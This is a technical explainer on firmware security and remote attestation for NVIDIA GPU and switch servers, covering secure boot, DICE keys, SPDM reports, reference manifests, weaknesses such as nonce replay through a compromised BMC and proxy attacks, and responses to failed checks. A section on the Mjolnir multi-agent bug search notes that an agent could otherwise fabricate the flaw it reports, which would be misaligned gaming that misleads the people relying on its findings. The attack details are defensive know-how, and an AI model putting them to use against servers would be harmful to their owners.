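The forum reply adds SEC2, a security microcontroller, after the GSP, but the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* states that SEC2 is not involved in the Hopper and Blackwell boot process. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the kernel documentation covers the steps up to the loading of the GSP's firmware, and SEC2 could start after that. The forum user who asked the question thought SEC2 handled decryption when the GPU runs in confidential computing mode.

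The kernel documentation describes the same path for Blackwell from the FSP onwards. A driver change that Hubbard (2026) sent from an NVIDIA address also treats Hopper and Blackwell alike, and keeps a different procedure for the older Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs. Neither source mentions the external chip, so they don't show whether it does the same job on Blackwell. There appears to be no public description of the boot order for Rubin, the next generation.

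Loading the GSP's firmware took more steps before Hopper. On Ampere GPUs, the driver had to extract code from the VBIOS and coordinate two processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, the VBIOS flash also held FWSEC, a program that verified firmware for several of the GPU's processors. Starting with Hopper, the process needs only one exchange of messages between the driver and the FSP, which leaves fewer places for a mistake.

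The GPU's firmware comes from two places, and an attacker needs different access to change each part. The FSP's firmware comes from flash on the board, so an attacker could try to change it by replacing the flash chip. The FMC comes from the host's memory, so an attacker who controls the operating system could try to replace it without opening the case. The signature check should stop both attacks.

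The signature check on the FMC needs two precautions that the kernel documentation doesn't describe. The driver supplies the public key along with the firmware, so an attacker could sign their own firmware and supply the matching key. The FSP therefore has to compare the key with something it already holds, usually a stored hash of the genuine key, as Regenscheid describes. The FSP also has to copy the FMC out of the host's memory before checking it, or the operating system could change it after the check. NVIDIA's engineers have probably done both, since the check would be nearly useless otherwise.

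Some of the GPU's behaviour depends on settings rather than firmware. The FSP gives access to settings that NVIDIA calls "knobs", including one for confidential computing mode. The GPU stores a persistent value for each knob and applies it at the next start. A GPU with genuine firmware can therefore start with confidential computing turned off.

### Why the GPU has two checks

The forum poster also asked why NVIDIA added an external chip when the FSP could already check its own firmware. Someone replied that the external chip controls the flash and authenticates updates, so it makes sense for it to read and authenticate the flash's contents too. The chip can also report on the flash without going through the GPU.

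Against an attacker with physical access, the GPU's boot ROM is probably more valuable than the external security chip, even though the chip starts first and could be considered the more fundamental root of trust. The boot ROM checks the firmware after it has entered the GPU, so it would also catch tampering by an implant between the chip and the GPU. But if the chip and the boot ROM accept the same signing key, anyone who steals that key can get past both.

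### Swapping the flash or removing the security chip

Caliptra is a block inside the data-centre chip it protects. Most alternatives are separate chips, including Microsoft's Cerberus, used in its Azure cloud, and products that follow Intel's PFR design. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is also a separate chip, but manufacturers don't have to use it to guard another processor's flash.

The table compares Caliptra's approach, an external chip that protects a processor with no check of its own, and a design that uses both.

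| What the attacker does | Check inside the processor only | External chip only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps in flash with altered firmware | Processor rejects it | External chip rejects it | External chip rejects it |
| Swaps in a flash imitation that changes its data after the check | Fails if the processor runs the copy it checked | May succeed | Processor rejects the altered data |
| Bypasses or replaces the external chip | There is no such chip | Can run any firmware | Processor still rejects unsigned firmware |

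Removing the external chip would probably stop the server from starting, because the processor depends on it for firmware and for release from reset. An attacker would have to replace both functions. A processor that doesn't verify firmware itself would then run whatever it receives. If the processor does verify it, the attacker gains less, but the server still loses the chip's write filter and recovery system.

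A verifier that requested a signed report from a replacement eRoT would find that the chip had no valid certificate, because NVIDIA doesn't support eRoT certificates issued by anyone else. But if the attacker left the real eRoT on the board, connected to a flash chip with genuine firmware, the eRoT could keep signing correct reports while the processor read different firmware from elsewhere.

An internal check such as Caliptra is much harder to remove than an external chip, because removing it would mean replacing the whole processor. The new processor would have a different secret and therefore a different identity, so an owner who had recorded the original identity could notice the swap. However, an external chip can protect older processors and simple parts that have no check of their own, and it can restore damaged firmware before the processor starts. A GPU server that needs to withstand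 physical attacks should have both.

### Two flaws in AMI's Tektagon

These designs assume that the security chip is safer than the firmware it checks. This is a reasonable assumption because the chip runs far less code than the BMC and communicates with only a few other chips.

The assumption matters because, as Regenscheid explains, other parts of the system can't detect when a root of trust misbehaves. An attacker who takes over the root of trust can make it approve altered firmware.

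The code that checks firmware can have simple mistakes too. AMI, the company behind MegaRAC, released an open-source edition of Tektagon, its PFR product, in October 2022. A researcher at NCC Group read the code and found two serious flaws in one afternoon.

The first flaw was in the code that handled messages from the BMC and the CPU's chipset. It stored incoming data in a 64-byte buffer without checking whether the buffer was full. The eight-bit counter for the next position could reach 255, so a sender could overwrite up to 192 bytes past the end. A similar mistake let a sender read other parts of the chip's memory, one byte at a time. NCC Group thought the most likely attacker was an intruder who already controlled the BMC, which is the kind of attacker a PFR chip is meant to stop.

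The second flaw was in the code that loaded a public key from the flash. It read the key's length from the flash and copied that many bytes into a 512-byte buffer without checking that they would fit. Someone who had altered the flash could overwrite other data in the security chip's memory. The software also lacked a common safeguard that detects this kind of damage, and NCC Group considered the flaw highly exploitable. The same mistake appeared in five places.

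This second flaw weakens the case for a security chip more than the first. Altered firmware on a replacement flash would normally fail the signature check, but this flaw could let data on the new flash compromise the program that runs the check. NCC Group worked from the source code and doesn't report an attack on a real server.

The repair took about ten months. NCC Group reported the flaws on 25 October 2022, and AMI missed two of its own target dates. A change on 6 April 2023 fixed the message flaw but only part of the key flaw, although NCC Group's summary lists both as fixed on that date. In July, AMI replied that the remaining faulty functions were in unused code, and NCC Group confirmed this in August. AMI issued no CVE numbers, so an owner searching a vulnerability database for Tektagon would not have found these flaws.

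### What AI agents found in other roots of trust

MacDonald and colleagues found flaws in all three open-source projects they examined, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one product. Their system, Mjolnir, divides the search among several AI agents. One summarises how the project works, which inputs are untrusted and which odd-looking code is there as a deliberate protection. Others each read one source file and report possible flaws. Another agent merges duplicate reports, and a reviewer then rejects any that the code doesn't support.

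Another agent then writes a test to trigger each remaining flaw, using the project's own testing tools. Mjolnir rejects any test that changes the code being examined, because an agent could otherwise create the flaw it claims to have found. Finally, the projects' maintainers judged the remaining reports. They judged only a sample of those from Gemini 4 Argon, one of the three AI models the researchers tried.

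| What Mjolnir searched | Lines of code | Reports confirmed | Reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra: main firmware | 12,500 | 37 | 2 |
| Caliptra: companion controller | 12,800 | 9 | 1 |
| Caliptra: identities for other components | 14,300 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan: first updatable boot stage | 1,300 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenTitan: hardware design | 23,500 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT: firmware for PFR-type chips | 7,800 | 10 | 1 |

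The 64 confirmed reports describe fewer than 64 separate bugs, because the researchers counted a bug again whenever another search found it. Mjolnir searched Caliptra's main firmware nine times, using three AI models. In the three searches with Gemini 3.8 Flash, maintainers confirmed 24 reports of about 16 separate bugs, so the overall total is probably 56 or fewer.

The maintainers also disagreed about what counts as a bug. Two of them judged the same 56 reports on Caliptra, which came from Mjolnir and simpler AI tools. One rejected 15 and the other rejected 32. The stricter one gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw without any other advantage. The researchers settled the disputed cases by re-examining the code.

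Mjolnir misses many bugs. In a test on the 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware that developers had fixed after the AI models' training data ended, it found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. So the projects almost certainly contain more flaws than the study reports. Attackers can run similar searches because the code is public, and a search of Caliptra's main firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model.

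MacDonald and colleagues didn't search any BMC firmware, so these findings don't show that security chips are less safe than the BMCs they protect. NVIDIA's team built working exploits against a BMC, whereas Mjolnir's tests ran on simulated hardware, and many of the problems it found were missing precautions. A security chip probably makes a server safer, but the owner needs to install its updates as promptly as the BMC's.

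The study doesn't rate the severity of the new bugs. Official ratings exist only for the five of the 34 older bugs that have CVE numbers.

| Flaw in Caliptra | Severity | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | High | Someone could bypass authentication of a firmware update for the companion controller |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Medium | An encryption check could fail to cover the start of a message |
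| CVE-2026-7328 | Medium | Less privileged software could stop the service or gain access to memory |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Medium | An attacker could bypass secure boot by changing firmware after the check |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Low | A debug token might not be tied to one device |

The flaw that bypasses secure boot is another TOCTOU flaw, this time in a root of trust. Some of the affected code is in Caliptra's permanent boot ROM, so a company that built the faulty version into a processor would have to block the attack another way or replace the processor.

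## Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot checks inside the server whether firmware may start, and the owner can't see what it accepted. If the check has a flaw, as it did on Supermicro's boards, a server can run altered firmware for months while appearing healthy. Measured boot and attestation let someone outside the server find out what started, but only if firmware that runs later can't change the earlier records.

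### A record that later code cannot undo

A TPM, the security chip that holds measurements for a CPU, stores them in registers that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which means that the chip joins the old value to a new hash, hashes the result and stores it:

new value = H(old value || H(firmware))

H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and || joins two values end to end. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) recommends the same calculation for any device that collects several measurements in one register. It is a design document for the Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware specifications.

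Suppose a processor starts in two stages, A and then B. Permanent code in the chip hashes A, extends the register and runs A. Stage A then does the same for B. The right-hand column shows what happens if an attacker has replaced A with an altered version, A′.

| Moment | Genuine A, then B | Altered A′, then B |
|---|---|---|
| After a reset | 0 | 0 |
| Just before the first stage runs | R₁ = H(0 \|\| H(A)) | R₁′ = H(0 \|\| H(A′)) |
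| Just before the second stage runs | R₂ = H(R₁ \|\| H(B)) | R₂′ = H(R₁′ \|\| H(B)) |

Once A′ is running, the attacker controls the processor and can extend the register with any value *x*. To hide the change, they need an *x* for which H(R₁′ || *x*) equals R₂. The best known way to find one is to guess, which would take about 2³⁸⁴ (4 × 10¹¹⁵) attempts with SHA-384. Resetting the processor doesn't help, because the permanent code would measure A′ again before running it. Palmer's design doesn't allow software to reset the register without also resetting the system it measures.

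A′ can still run an altered second stage and record the hash of the genuine B. The final value would be wrong anyway because of A′, but nobody could tell from it that the second stage was altered too. The record is therefore reliable only up to and including the first altered stage.

The verifier also can't tell from a single final value which stage changed. The device can keep a log of the individual hashes, from which the verifier can recalculate the final value. If the result matches the signed register value, the log is complete and in the right order. Editing the log would change the result, so the log doesn't need separate protection.

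The formula protects the recorded hash, but the processor must also run the same bytes it hashed. In the Boot Guard attack, the TPM held the correct hash while the CPU ran different code. Palmer proposes checking firmware on external flash every time the processor reads it, piece by piece if the processor loads it that way.

Designers also have to choose what to measure. Palmer requires measuring code, security settings and anything else that affects security, but excludes data that changes often in normal use because it would make healthy devices keep failing the check. The design also suggests measuring the serial number that many flash chips carry from the factory, which could reveal a swapped chip even if the new one contained genuine firmware.

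### Keys that depend on the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) ties a device's keys to its firmware, so altered firmware can't sign with the genuine firmware's key. Each chip starts with a random device secret, and the start-up code derives a new secret for each stage:

S₁ = F(device secret, H(A))

S₂ = F(S₁, H(B))

F is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from S₁ to the device secret. With the same two stages as before, the process goes like this:

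1. The permanent code hashes A and derives S₁ from that hash and the device secret.
2. It blocks access to the device secret until the next reset, then starts A and gives it S₁.
3. A hashes B, derives S₂, erases S₁ and starts B with S₂.
4. Each stage can turn its own secret into a private key and a matching public key.

If an attacker replaces A with A′, the permanent code derives F(device secret, H(A′)) instead. A′ can't calculate S₁ because it has no access to the device secret. It also can't calculate S₂, so B gets the wrong secret even though B is unchanged.

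A verifier could infer little from a new key alone, because it has no advance record of what each device's key should be. Each stage therefore signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and hash. The permanent code issues A′ a valid certificate, but the certificate contains H(A′), which doesn't match the published hash.

NVIDIA uses this on its ConnectX-9 network card. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (CoRIM is a file format for reference measurements), two of the card's measurements are firmware identifiers that should match values in the fifth- and sixth-level certificates of its chain. Altered firmware could report a false identifier but couldn't change the certificate that the previous stage signed. NVIDIA also states that the certificate chains of its external security chips (eRoTs) comply with the DICE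 standards.

An ordinary firmware update also changes the keys, so an owner who keeps a list of trusted attestation keys has to revise it. Palmer's design partly avoids this by giving each device a separate identity key, which Palmer calls a "trustworthy serial number". The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so the owner can still recognise the device after the attestation key changes. Including the firmware's hash in the attestation key is optional in this design, so a device can meet the specification without DICE's protection.

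All of these keys are secure only if the device secret stays secret. Palmer recommends that each chip generate its own secret, because a factory that creates the secrets and loads them into chips could leak them. The manufacturer has to disclose which method it used.

### The SPDM exchange

Servers contain devices from many manufacturers, which need a common way to present certificates and measurements. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides one. The party that asks is the requester, and the device that answers is the responder. A full exchange has five steps:

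1. The two sides establish which functions and cryptographic algorithms they both support.
2. The requester asks for the device's certificates and follows the chain to a root key that it already trusts.
3. The requester sends a random challenge, and the device signs it to show that it holds the private key.
4. The requester sends a fresh nonce and asks for measurements. The device signs the measurements together with the nonce.
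5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with its references.

SPDM makes the third step optional, but Palmer's design requires it. Certificates are public, so a counterfeit device could present a copy of a genuine device's chain, but it would fail the challenge because it doesn't have the private key. The step also lets a server save time at later starts by storing chains it has already verified, without trusting every device that presents one.

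A network card with altered firmware may be able to read the host's memory as soon as the server connects it to PCIe, the main data connection for such cards. Palmer describes a start-up sequence in which the server powers the card but keeps its PCIe connection in reset until the card passes verification. Cards should be ready to answer within 15 seconds of receiving power.

Palmer lets the manufacturer put the verifier in the CPU, in a trusted BMC or in a separate service. HPE's iLO 6 controller takes the second approach. Since version 1.10 it has used SPDM to check PCIe cards and solid-state drives attached to the CPU, and it reports the results through its own logs, alerts and web page. This helps against a bad card, but an intruder who controls the iLO could make it display a pass for anything. An owner worried about the BMC can guard against this by having it forward the signed measurements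 to a verifier elsewhere.

### Requesting reports from a GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray works this way. It has five eRoTs, one each for the BMC, the CPU, the FPGA and two NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA says the BMC acts as the SPDM requester and collects the signed measurements. The verifier logs in to the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and sends a nonce with each request. The BMC gathers the measurements as a background task, so the verifier collects the result later.

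The verifier can also request the report through NVUE, the management interface of the switch's operating system. The nonce is optional there, and if the verifier omits it, the BMC generates one. An intruder on the BMC could then supply a genuine report from before the attack, with its original nonce. The signature would be valid, and the verifier would have no nonce of its own to check against the report. A verifier should therefore always generate the nonce itself.

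Each eRoT returns 64 measurements, so a complete check of the tray returns 320. NVIDIA's March 2026 table gives reference values for 28 of the 64, and the other 36 need no comparison.

| What the measurements cover | Entries | Number with references |
|---|---|---|
| Report format, component type and device model | 1, 2, 64 | 3 |
| The eRoT's own firmware | 4–6, 27, 28 | 5 |
| The protected component's firmware | 9, 10, 31, 32, 62, 63 | 6 |
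| Fuses, security versions and revocation mode | 13–20 | 8 |
| Configuration pins and firmware keys | 45–49 | 5 |
| Debug-token history | 51 | 1 |

Of the other 36 entries, 24 are reserved or no longer in use. The remaining 12 contain information such as serial numbers, build dates and version numbers. A missing reference for the version number does little harm, because the hash identifies the firmware far more reliably. The table has no entry for the flash chip's serial number, so these reports don't include Palmer's suggested check for swapped chips.

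Two of the fuse entries can be used to check whether a particular server has raised its minimum firmware version, a question from the previous section. Entry 14 is a hash of the anti-rollback fuses for the eRoT's own firmware, and entry 16 is the equivalent for the component. Both have reference values, so a tray that never raised its minimum should fail the comparison if the release's values reflect a raised one.

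### Signed reference files

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files called Concise Reference Integrity Manifests (CoRIMs). Each contains one or more smaller sets of values called CoMIDs. The tray has four CoMIDs for its five eRoTs because the two NVSwitches should run the same firmware. NVIDIA groups the CoMIDs into three CoRIMs to match the tray's three update packages. The BMC package always includes an FPGA image, so its CoRIM covers both the BMC and the FPGA.

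The verifier uses the files in this order:

1. It checks the CoRIM's signature and certificates.
2. It picks the CoMID that matches the eRoT. Entry 64 identifies the right one.
3. It compares every measurement that has a reference and ignores the others.

A verifier that compares an NVSwitch report with the CPU's CoMID will always find a mismatch, and could raise a false alarm about a healthy tray. An owner can also cause a false alarm by installing a new BMC image without the accompanying FPGA image, unless the FPGA's firmware is the same in both releases.

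NVIDIA's signing chain has three levels: a root authority, an authority for each product and the key that signs the file. For this chain, the CoRIM contains only the last certificate's web address and hash. An attacker could sign a false CoRIM with their own key and include the address and correct hash of their own certificate. In the first step, the verifier therefore has to follow the chain to NVIDIA's root and not stop when the hash matches.

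*nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, criticises this arrangement. It examines a file for the ConnectX-7 network card and recommends including the whole certificate chain in the standard place for it. The signing certificate for that card is valid for 15 years, from 2025 to the end of 2039, so verifiers also need to check whether NVIDIA has revoked it.

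A CoRIM can be correctly signed and still be the wrong one to use, because NVIDIA provides reference measurements with each release and an old, vulnerable image will match the old release's file. If the server or its operator can choose the file, an attacker can install the old firmware and point the verifier to the old measurements. The owner needs a separate list of the releases that are still acceptable.

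### Reading a mismatch

The next table shows how five events would affect the most useful entries in one eRoT's report, assuming the owner accepts only the current release and the eRoT has updated its stored hashes. "Active" means the copy the component started from, and "inactive" means the other copy.

| What happened | Booted image (62) | Active slot (9) | Inactive slot (10) | Active security version (18) | Debug history (51) |
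|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker altered one copy, and the eRoT started the other | Matches | Matches | Differs | Matches | Matches |
| An altered image got past the signature check | Differs | Differs | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| An attacker installed an old signed release in both slots | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs if the old release has a lower number | Matches |
| Someone installed a debug token and removed it | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches | Differs |
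| An update finished, but the copy to the second slot has not | Matches | Matches | Differs | Matches | Matches |

The old release may have the same security version as the current one, because manufacturers don't raise that number for every update, but the hashes still differ. Entry 18 can therefore help show what happened, but it is a poor substitute for the hash.

The first and last rows look the same, although one is an attack and the other is routine maintenance. NVIDIA's references are based on both slots holding the same image, so after an update entry 10 fails until the background copy to the second slot finishes. Entry 32, a hash of the inactive image's metadata, can fail for the same reason. If the update was to the eRoT itself, the entries for its inactive slot, 6 and 28, will differ instead.

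The verifier can distinguish the two cases by checking the unexpected value. After an update, the hash in entry 10 should match the previous release. If it matches no release, the second slot is damaged or somebody has altered it. If it matches the previous release, the verifier should request the measurement again after several minutes, because an attacker could also have put an old image there. The two NVSwitches can also disagree briefly when one receives its update before the other.

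### What "cached" leaves uncertain

NVIDIA labels entries 9 and 10, the component's hashes for the two slots, as "cached". The eRoT evidently reports stored values for these hashes, but NVIDIA doesn't explain what makes it recalculate them. It might do so at every start, after every update, at regular intervals or whenever a verifier requests them.

The difference matters if someone rewrites the flash while the tray is running. Entry 62 covers the image that started, so it should remain correct. If the eRoT rereads the flash for each report, entry 9 will change in the next report, and the mismatch will show that someone altered the flash after start-up. If the eRoT calculates the hashes only at start-up, both entries will match their references until the next restart, however often the verifier requests a report.

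The nonce proves that the eRoT signed the report recently, but the hash inside could be weeks old. Palmer's design requires devices to return fresh measurements every time and to use SPDM 1.2 or later. NVIDIA says its attestation follows Open Compute Project guidelines, but the switch tray uses SPDM 1.1, so it doesn't meet the June 2023 version of Palmer's design.

An operator could find out by installing a known update on a test tray and requesting reports before and after the restart, although unauthorised changes might be handled differently from updates. Until NVIDIA documents the behaviour, it is safer to restart the tray and then request a report before trusting the tray with sensitive work, because the eRoT has to read the flash during the restart to authenticate the firmware.

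### Bootloaders and UEFI settings

The CPU's eRoT measures the UEFI firmware in flash, but it can't measure the bootloaders that run next, because they load from the switch's disk, which the eRoT doesn't control. NVIDIA also can't publish one correct hash for the whole area where the UEFI firmware stores settings, because settings differ between healthy machines.

The CPU therefore measures the bootloaders and the security settings while it uses them, and extends the results into a TPM. The TPM's registers are called platform configuration registers (PCRs). NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches explains the division:

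| Register | What it records | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | UEFI firmware | The UEFI firmware itself |
| PCR 4 | Two bootloaders, Shim and GRUB, and the operating system's kernel | Each program measures the next |
| PCR 7 | Secure Boot policy, including the certificates that verified each part | The UEFI firmware and Shim |

Applying the extend formula three times gives the value of PCR 4, ignoring any other events that the firmware records there. The register starts at 0 and becomes H(0 || H(Shim)) before Shim runs. GRUB's hash and then the kernel's hash extend it in the same way.

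The eRoT's write filter has to leave settings writable, so it doesn't stop an attacker from turning off Secure Boot on a switch tray. If that happens, PCR 7 should change.

The UEFI firmware records its own measurement in PCR 0, so altered firmware could record a false hash there. The eRoT measures the same firmware from outside before the CPU runs it, which makes the two records together stronger evidence than either alone.

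A verifier obtains the TPM's record as a quote, a signed statement of selected register values and a nonce. The TPM signs it with a private key that stays inside the chip. NVIDIA installs this key before delivery, and its certificate chains through the provisioning facility and an intermediate authority to NVIDIA's root. The TPM's manufacturer certifies a different key, which can only decrypt and so cannot sign quotes.

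The BMC has no access to the quote, so the verifier has to request it through NVUE on the CPU's management network. For the same reason, an intruder on the BMC can't withhold the quote. NVUE also supplies the eRoTs' reports, so the verifier can collect both over one connection.

NVIDIA (2025) publishes reference values for PCR 0 and PCR 7 but not for PCR 4, the register that covers the bootloaders. An attacker could exploit this gap by installing an old version of GRUB that has a known flaw but a valid signature. PCR 7 may not change, because the same certificate verifies the old and new versions. PCR 4 does change, but a verifier that relies only on NVIDIA's reference values would not check it.

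The owner can close this gap by recording PCR 4 on a tray they trust and comparing later quotes with that value. Palmer lists this approach, accepting a device on first use and requiring later measurements to match, among the common ways to establish trust. The owner must record a new value after every legitimate bootloader or kernel update. The approach also fails if someone altered the tray before the first recording, so the owner should first install the operating system from a trusted copy.

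### Equivalents for GPU compute trays

The switch tray connects the GPUs, which are on the compute trays along with the model weights. Much less public documentation exists for the compute trays. *Appendix B* of NVIDIA's description of a GB300 cluster lists 18 compute trays per rack and two Grace CPUs per tray. A table of eRoT measurements is public for the switch tray, but there appears to be no such table for the compute trays.

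Version 6.0 of the documentation, which has no date in NVIDIA's revision history, follows the March 2026 version. It still lists the eRoT as a supported device but seems to include no new eRoT measurement table, so the March table is the latest public one for switch trays.

Some parts of a compute tray do have public equivalents.

| Part | What signs the report | Public references |
|---|---|---|
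| GPU | The GPU itself | Files for the driver and the VBIOS |
| ConnectX-8 network card | The card itself | CoRIM |
| BlueField-3 network card | An internal root of trust for its processors and network functions, and an eRoT for the card's own BMC | CoRIM for the card |
| Tray's BMC and Grace CPUs | Probably eRoTs, as on the switch tray | No public measurement table |

NVIDIA's online reference service has CoRIMs for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. A BlueField-3 needs two requests because its two roots of trust cover different firmware. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* says the client must supply a new 32-byte nonce each time, and the card's BMC logs every request.

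The card's measurements also differ from those of an eRoT. In the latest format for the ConnectX-9, 16 of 51 entries have reference values, including hashes of the firmware and its configuration. The card records whether someone has used a debug token since the last reset, whereas the eRoT counts every token installation over its lifetime. An attacker who used a token on the card and then reset the card would leave no trace in that entry, so it is worth requesting reports from a card before restarting the server as well as afterwards.

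A company that wants to run model weights on a rented GB300 should ask the provider for the compute tray's measurement list and reference values. Without them, it can verify the GPUs and network cards but has to trust the provider about much of the tray's other firmware.

### A GPU's own report

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes confidential computing on Hopper GPUs as separating the roles of model owner, data owner and compute provider. The model owner has the most to lose if the weights leak, so they, or someone they trust, should verify the GPU before it receives the weights.

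A user on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the process for Hopper:

1. The verifier generates a nonce.
2. Software on the host passes the nonce to the GPU's driver, which asks the GSP, the GPU's management processor, for signed measurements.
3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate, follows its chain and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it.
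4. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature on the report.
5. It compares the measurements with the references for the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware.

The user posted these steps while asking what the driver measurements cover, so they reflect an informed customer's understanding, not a specification. A poster in another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, reasoned that the part that signs the report must be inside the GPU. If so, the GPU's report would be independent of the external security chip on its board. If the external chip reported genuine firmware in the flash and the GPU reported something else, the owner would have good reason to suspect tampering between the two.

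The references come from the same NVIDIA service as the network-card files. The IETF page, which describes the service as of April 2025, shows separate files for each driver and VBIOS release. A verifier needs both, because a GPU with genuine boot firmware could still use an unapproved driver. At that time, only the ConnectX-7 files used CoRIM, and the GPU files were in an older format.

Customers can run this comparison on their own computers or use NVIDIA's hosted verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks the report and returns a signed result. The hosted service is easier to use and hard for the owner of the GPU server to tamper with. However, it means that NVIDIA checks the report as well as issuing the GPU's certificate and publishing the references. Customers have good reason to run the verifier themselves if they want to accept only certain releases or keep their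 own record of every report.

The customer has to act on the attestation result. Matching firmware hashes don't show that confidential computing is on, so the customer should confirm that it is before sending any model weights.

### What to do when the check fails

Palmer's design lets the operator admit, repair, isolate or disable a device that fails, and the right choice depends on what failed.

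| Result | Possible harmless cause | Possible attack | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report arrives | Network fault or BMC restart | An intruder is withholding the report | Release no keys, and try again by another route |
| The certificate or signature is invalid | The certificate expired while the part was in storage | Someone replaced the security chip | Isolate the server and inspect the part |
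| Only the inactive slot differs | The background copy hasn't finished | Someone altered the second copy | Release no keys, and ask again after several minutes |
| The booted image differs | The verifier used the wrong reference file | The server is running old or altered firmware | Isolate the server, save a copy of the firmware, then reflash |
| The debug history differs | A documented repair | Someone opened debug access | Isolate the server and compare the count with repair records |

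Withholding keys is the most reliable response to a failed check. The owner stores and sends the weights only in encrypted form, and a key server elsewhere releases the decryption key only after the GPU server passes the check. A GPU server that fails or sends no report never gets the key. Unlike a remote shutdown, this doesn't depend on the suspect machine carrying out a command.

The key server must treat a missing report as a failure. Otherwise, an intruder on the BMC could avoid the check by blocking the report. Palmer lets operators log an error and continue, which may be tolerable for a faulty fan controller but not for a server that handles valuable weights.

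If a later check fails while the server is running a model, it is too late to withhold the key. The operator should cut the server's network connections using equipment outside the server, because an attacker may control the server's own firewall. The owner should then assume that an attacker may have copied the weights.

Before reflashing, the operator should save a copy of both slots as evidence. An update through a compromised BMC may not work, as owners of servers with iLOBleed found, so writing the flash through the security chip or with a tool attached by hand is safer. Palmer requires a device whose state has changed to repeat the complete attestation, so the operator should restart the server and check everything again, including the certificates.

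If the same mismatch returns after a successful reflash, the cause is probably outside the flash contents or in firmware that the operator didn't replace. Someone then has to open the case and inspect or replace the board. The same applies if a device presents a different identity key and nobody has a record of replacing the device.

Firmware checks are also useful when nothing seems wrong. Palmer suggests them at provisioning, at first deployment, at intervals during use, when a server changes purpose and when it leaves service. A cloud provider should add a check between bare-metal customers. In Eclypsium's test on IBM's cloud, comparing the BMC firmware with a reference hash would have caught the single flipped bit before the next customer received the server.

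## What an attestation report leaves unproved, and the physical checks that help

A verifier can check every signature, nonce and reference value correctly and still trust a machine it shouldn't. The report may come from another server, or an attacker may have stolen the signing key. The firmware or memory may have changed since the measurement, and some code never gets measured. Better protocols can fix some of these problems, but others require somebody to know where the hardware is and whether anyone has opened it.

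### What a dishonest BMC can do with a report

Suppose an intruder controls the BMC of a GB200 switch tray, and an NVSwitch in the tray is running altered firmware. The BMC passes the eRoTs' reports to the verifier. The next report from the NVSwitch's eRoT will contain the wrong hash, and the intruder wants to hide it.

| What the intruder makes the BMC do | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Change the hash in the report | The signature doesn't match |
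| Sign a false report with another key | The certificate chain doesn't lead to NVIDIA |
| Send last week's report | The nonce is wrong |
| Send nothing | The report is missing |
| Pass the nonce to a healthy tray and return that tray's report | Nothing wrong, unless the verifier knows which device should answer |

The BMC can withhold a report but can't forge one, because the signing key never leaves the eRoT. A more dangerous attack is to relay a healthy tray's report, which requires no forgery.

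### A genuine report from another machine

*Attestation Waves* (Delgado-Lozano, Martínez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) calls this a proxy attack. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent the attack, because the other machine signs that nonce too.

An owner can prevent an intruder from using another device's report by recording each device's identity key on delivery and rejecting reports from any other device. The intruder would then need a good report from the eRoT attached to the altered firmware.

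This is harder for a tenant, who may not know which devices are in the rented server. A list from the provider is little help if the tenant suspects the provider. The tenant can instead encrypt the data so that only the device that signed the report can decrypt it. Then, if an attacker relays a report from a healthy machine, only that machine can read the data.

Tenants may also want to know whose building the machine is in. A protected virtual machine's report can show that the CPU is genuine, but a genuine CPU could be in an attacker's workshop. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying this report to the measured boot of the provider's host. The verifier compares the measurement registers in the two records, which is meant to stop an attacker from combining records from different machines. According to the paper's analysis, the design defeats six kinds of attack, but all six use only software.

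Another method uses the time a reply takes to arrive. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines a fingerprint of the GPU chip with a rough check of its location. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a computer at a known place gets a reply after time *t*, the machine that answered is at most this far away:

*r* = *ct* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Suppose a provider claims that a GPU is in Frankfurt, but a computer in Singapore gets a reply from the GPU in 10 milliseconds. The GPU must be within 1,500 km of Singapore. Frankfurt is about 10,300 km away, so the claim is wrong by at least 8,800 km. The verifier repeats this from several places, and each measurement gives a circle that the GPU must be inside. It rejects any claimed location that falls outside one or more of the circles.

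The method is better at disproving a location than at confirming one. A provider can delay its replies, which makes every circle larger, until they no longer rule out any location. To confirm that the GPU is near Frankfurt, a computer near Frankfurt must receive a fast reply signed with a key that only the GPU has, because otherwise any computer in Frankfurt could have answered.

A computer's registered location can also be wrong. Of the 169 computers that responded in the study, one had a reply time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The method discards such a result when it conflicts with the others.

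Timing won't reveal a relay between neighbouring racks. An extra 100 metres of cable adds about a millionth of a second to the round trip, far less than the normal variation in network delays. The verifier still needs a recorded identity or a key tied to the device.

### TEE.fail and stolen signing keys

All these remedies assume that only the genuine device has its signing key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such a key from an Intel server CPU. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area whose contents even the computer's administrator shouldn't be able to read.

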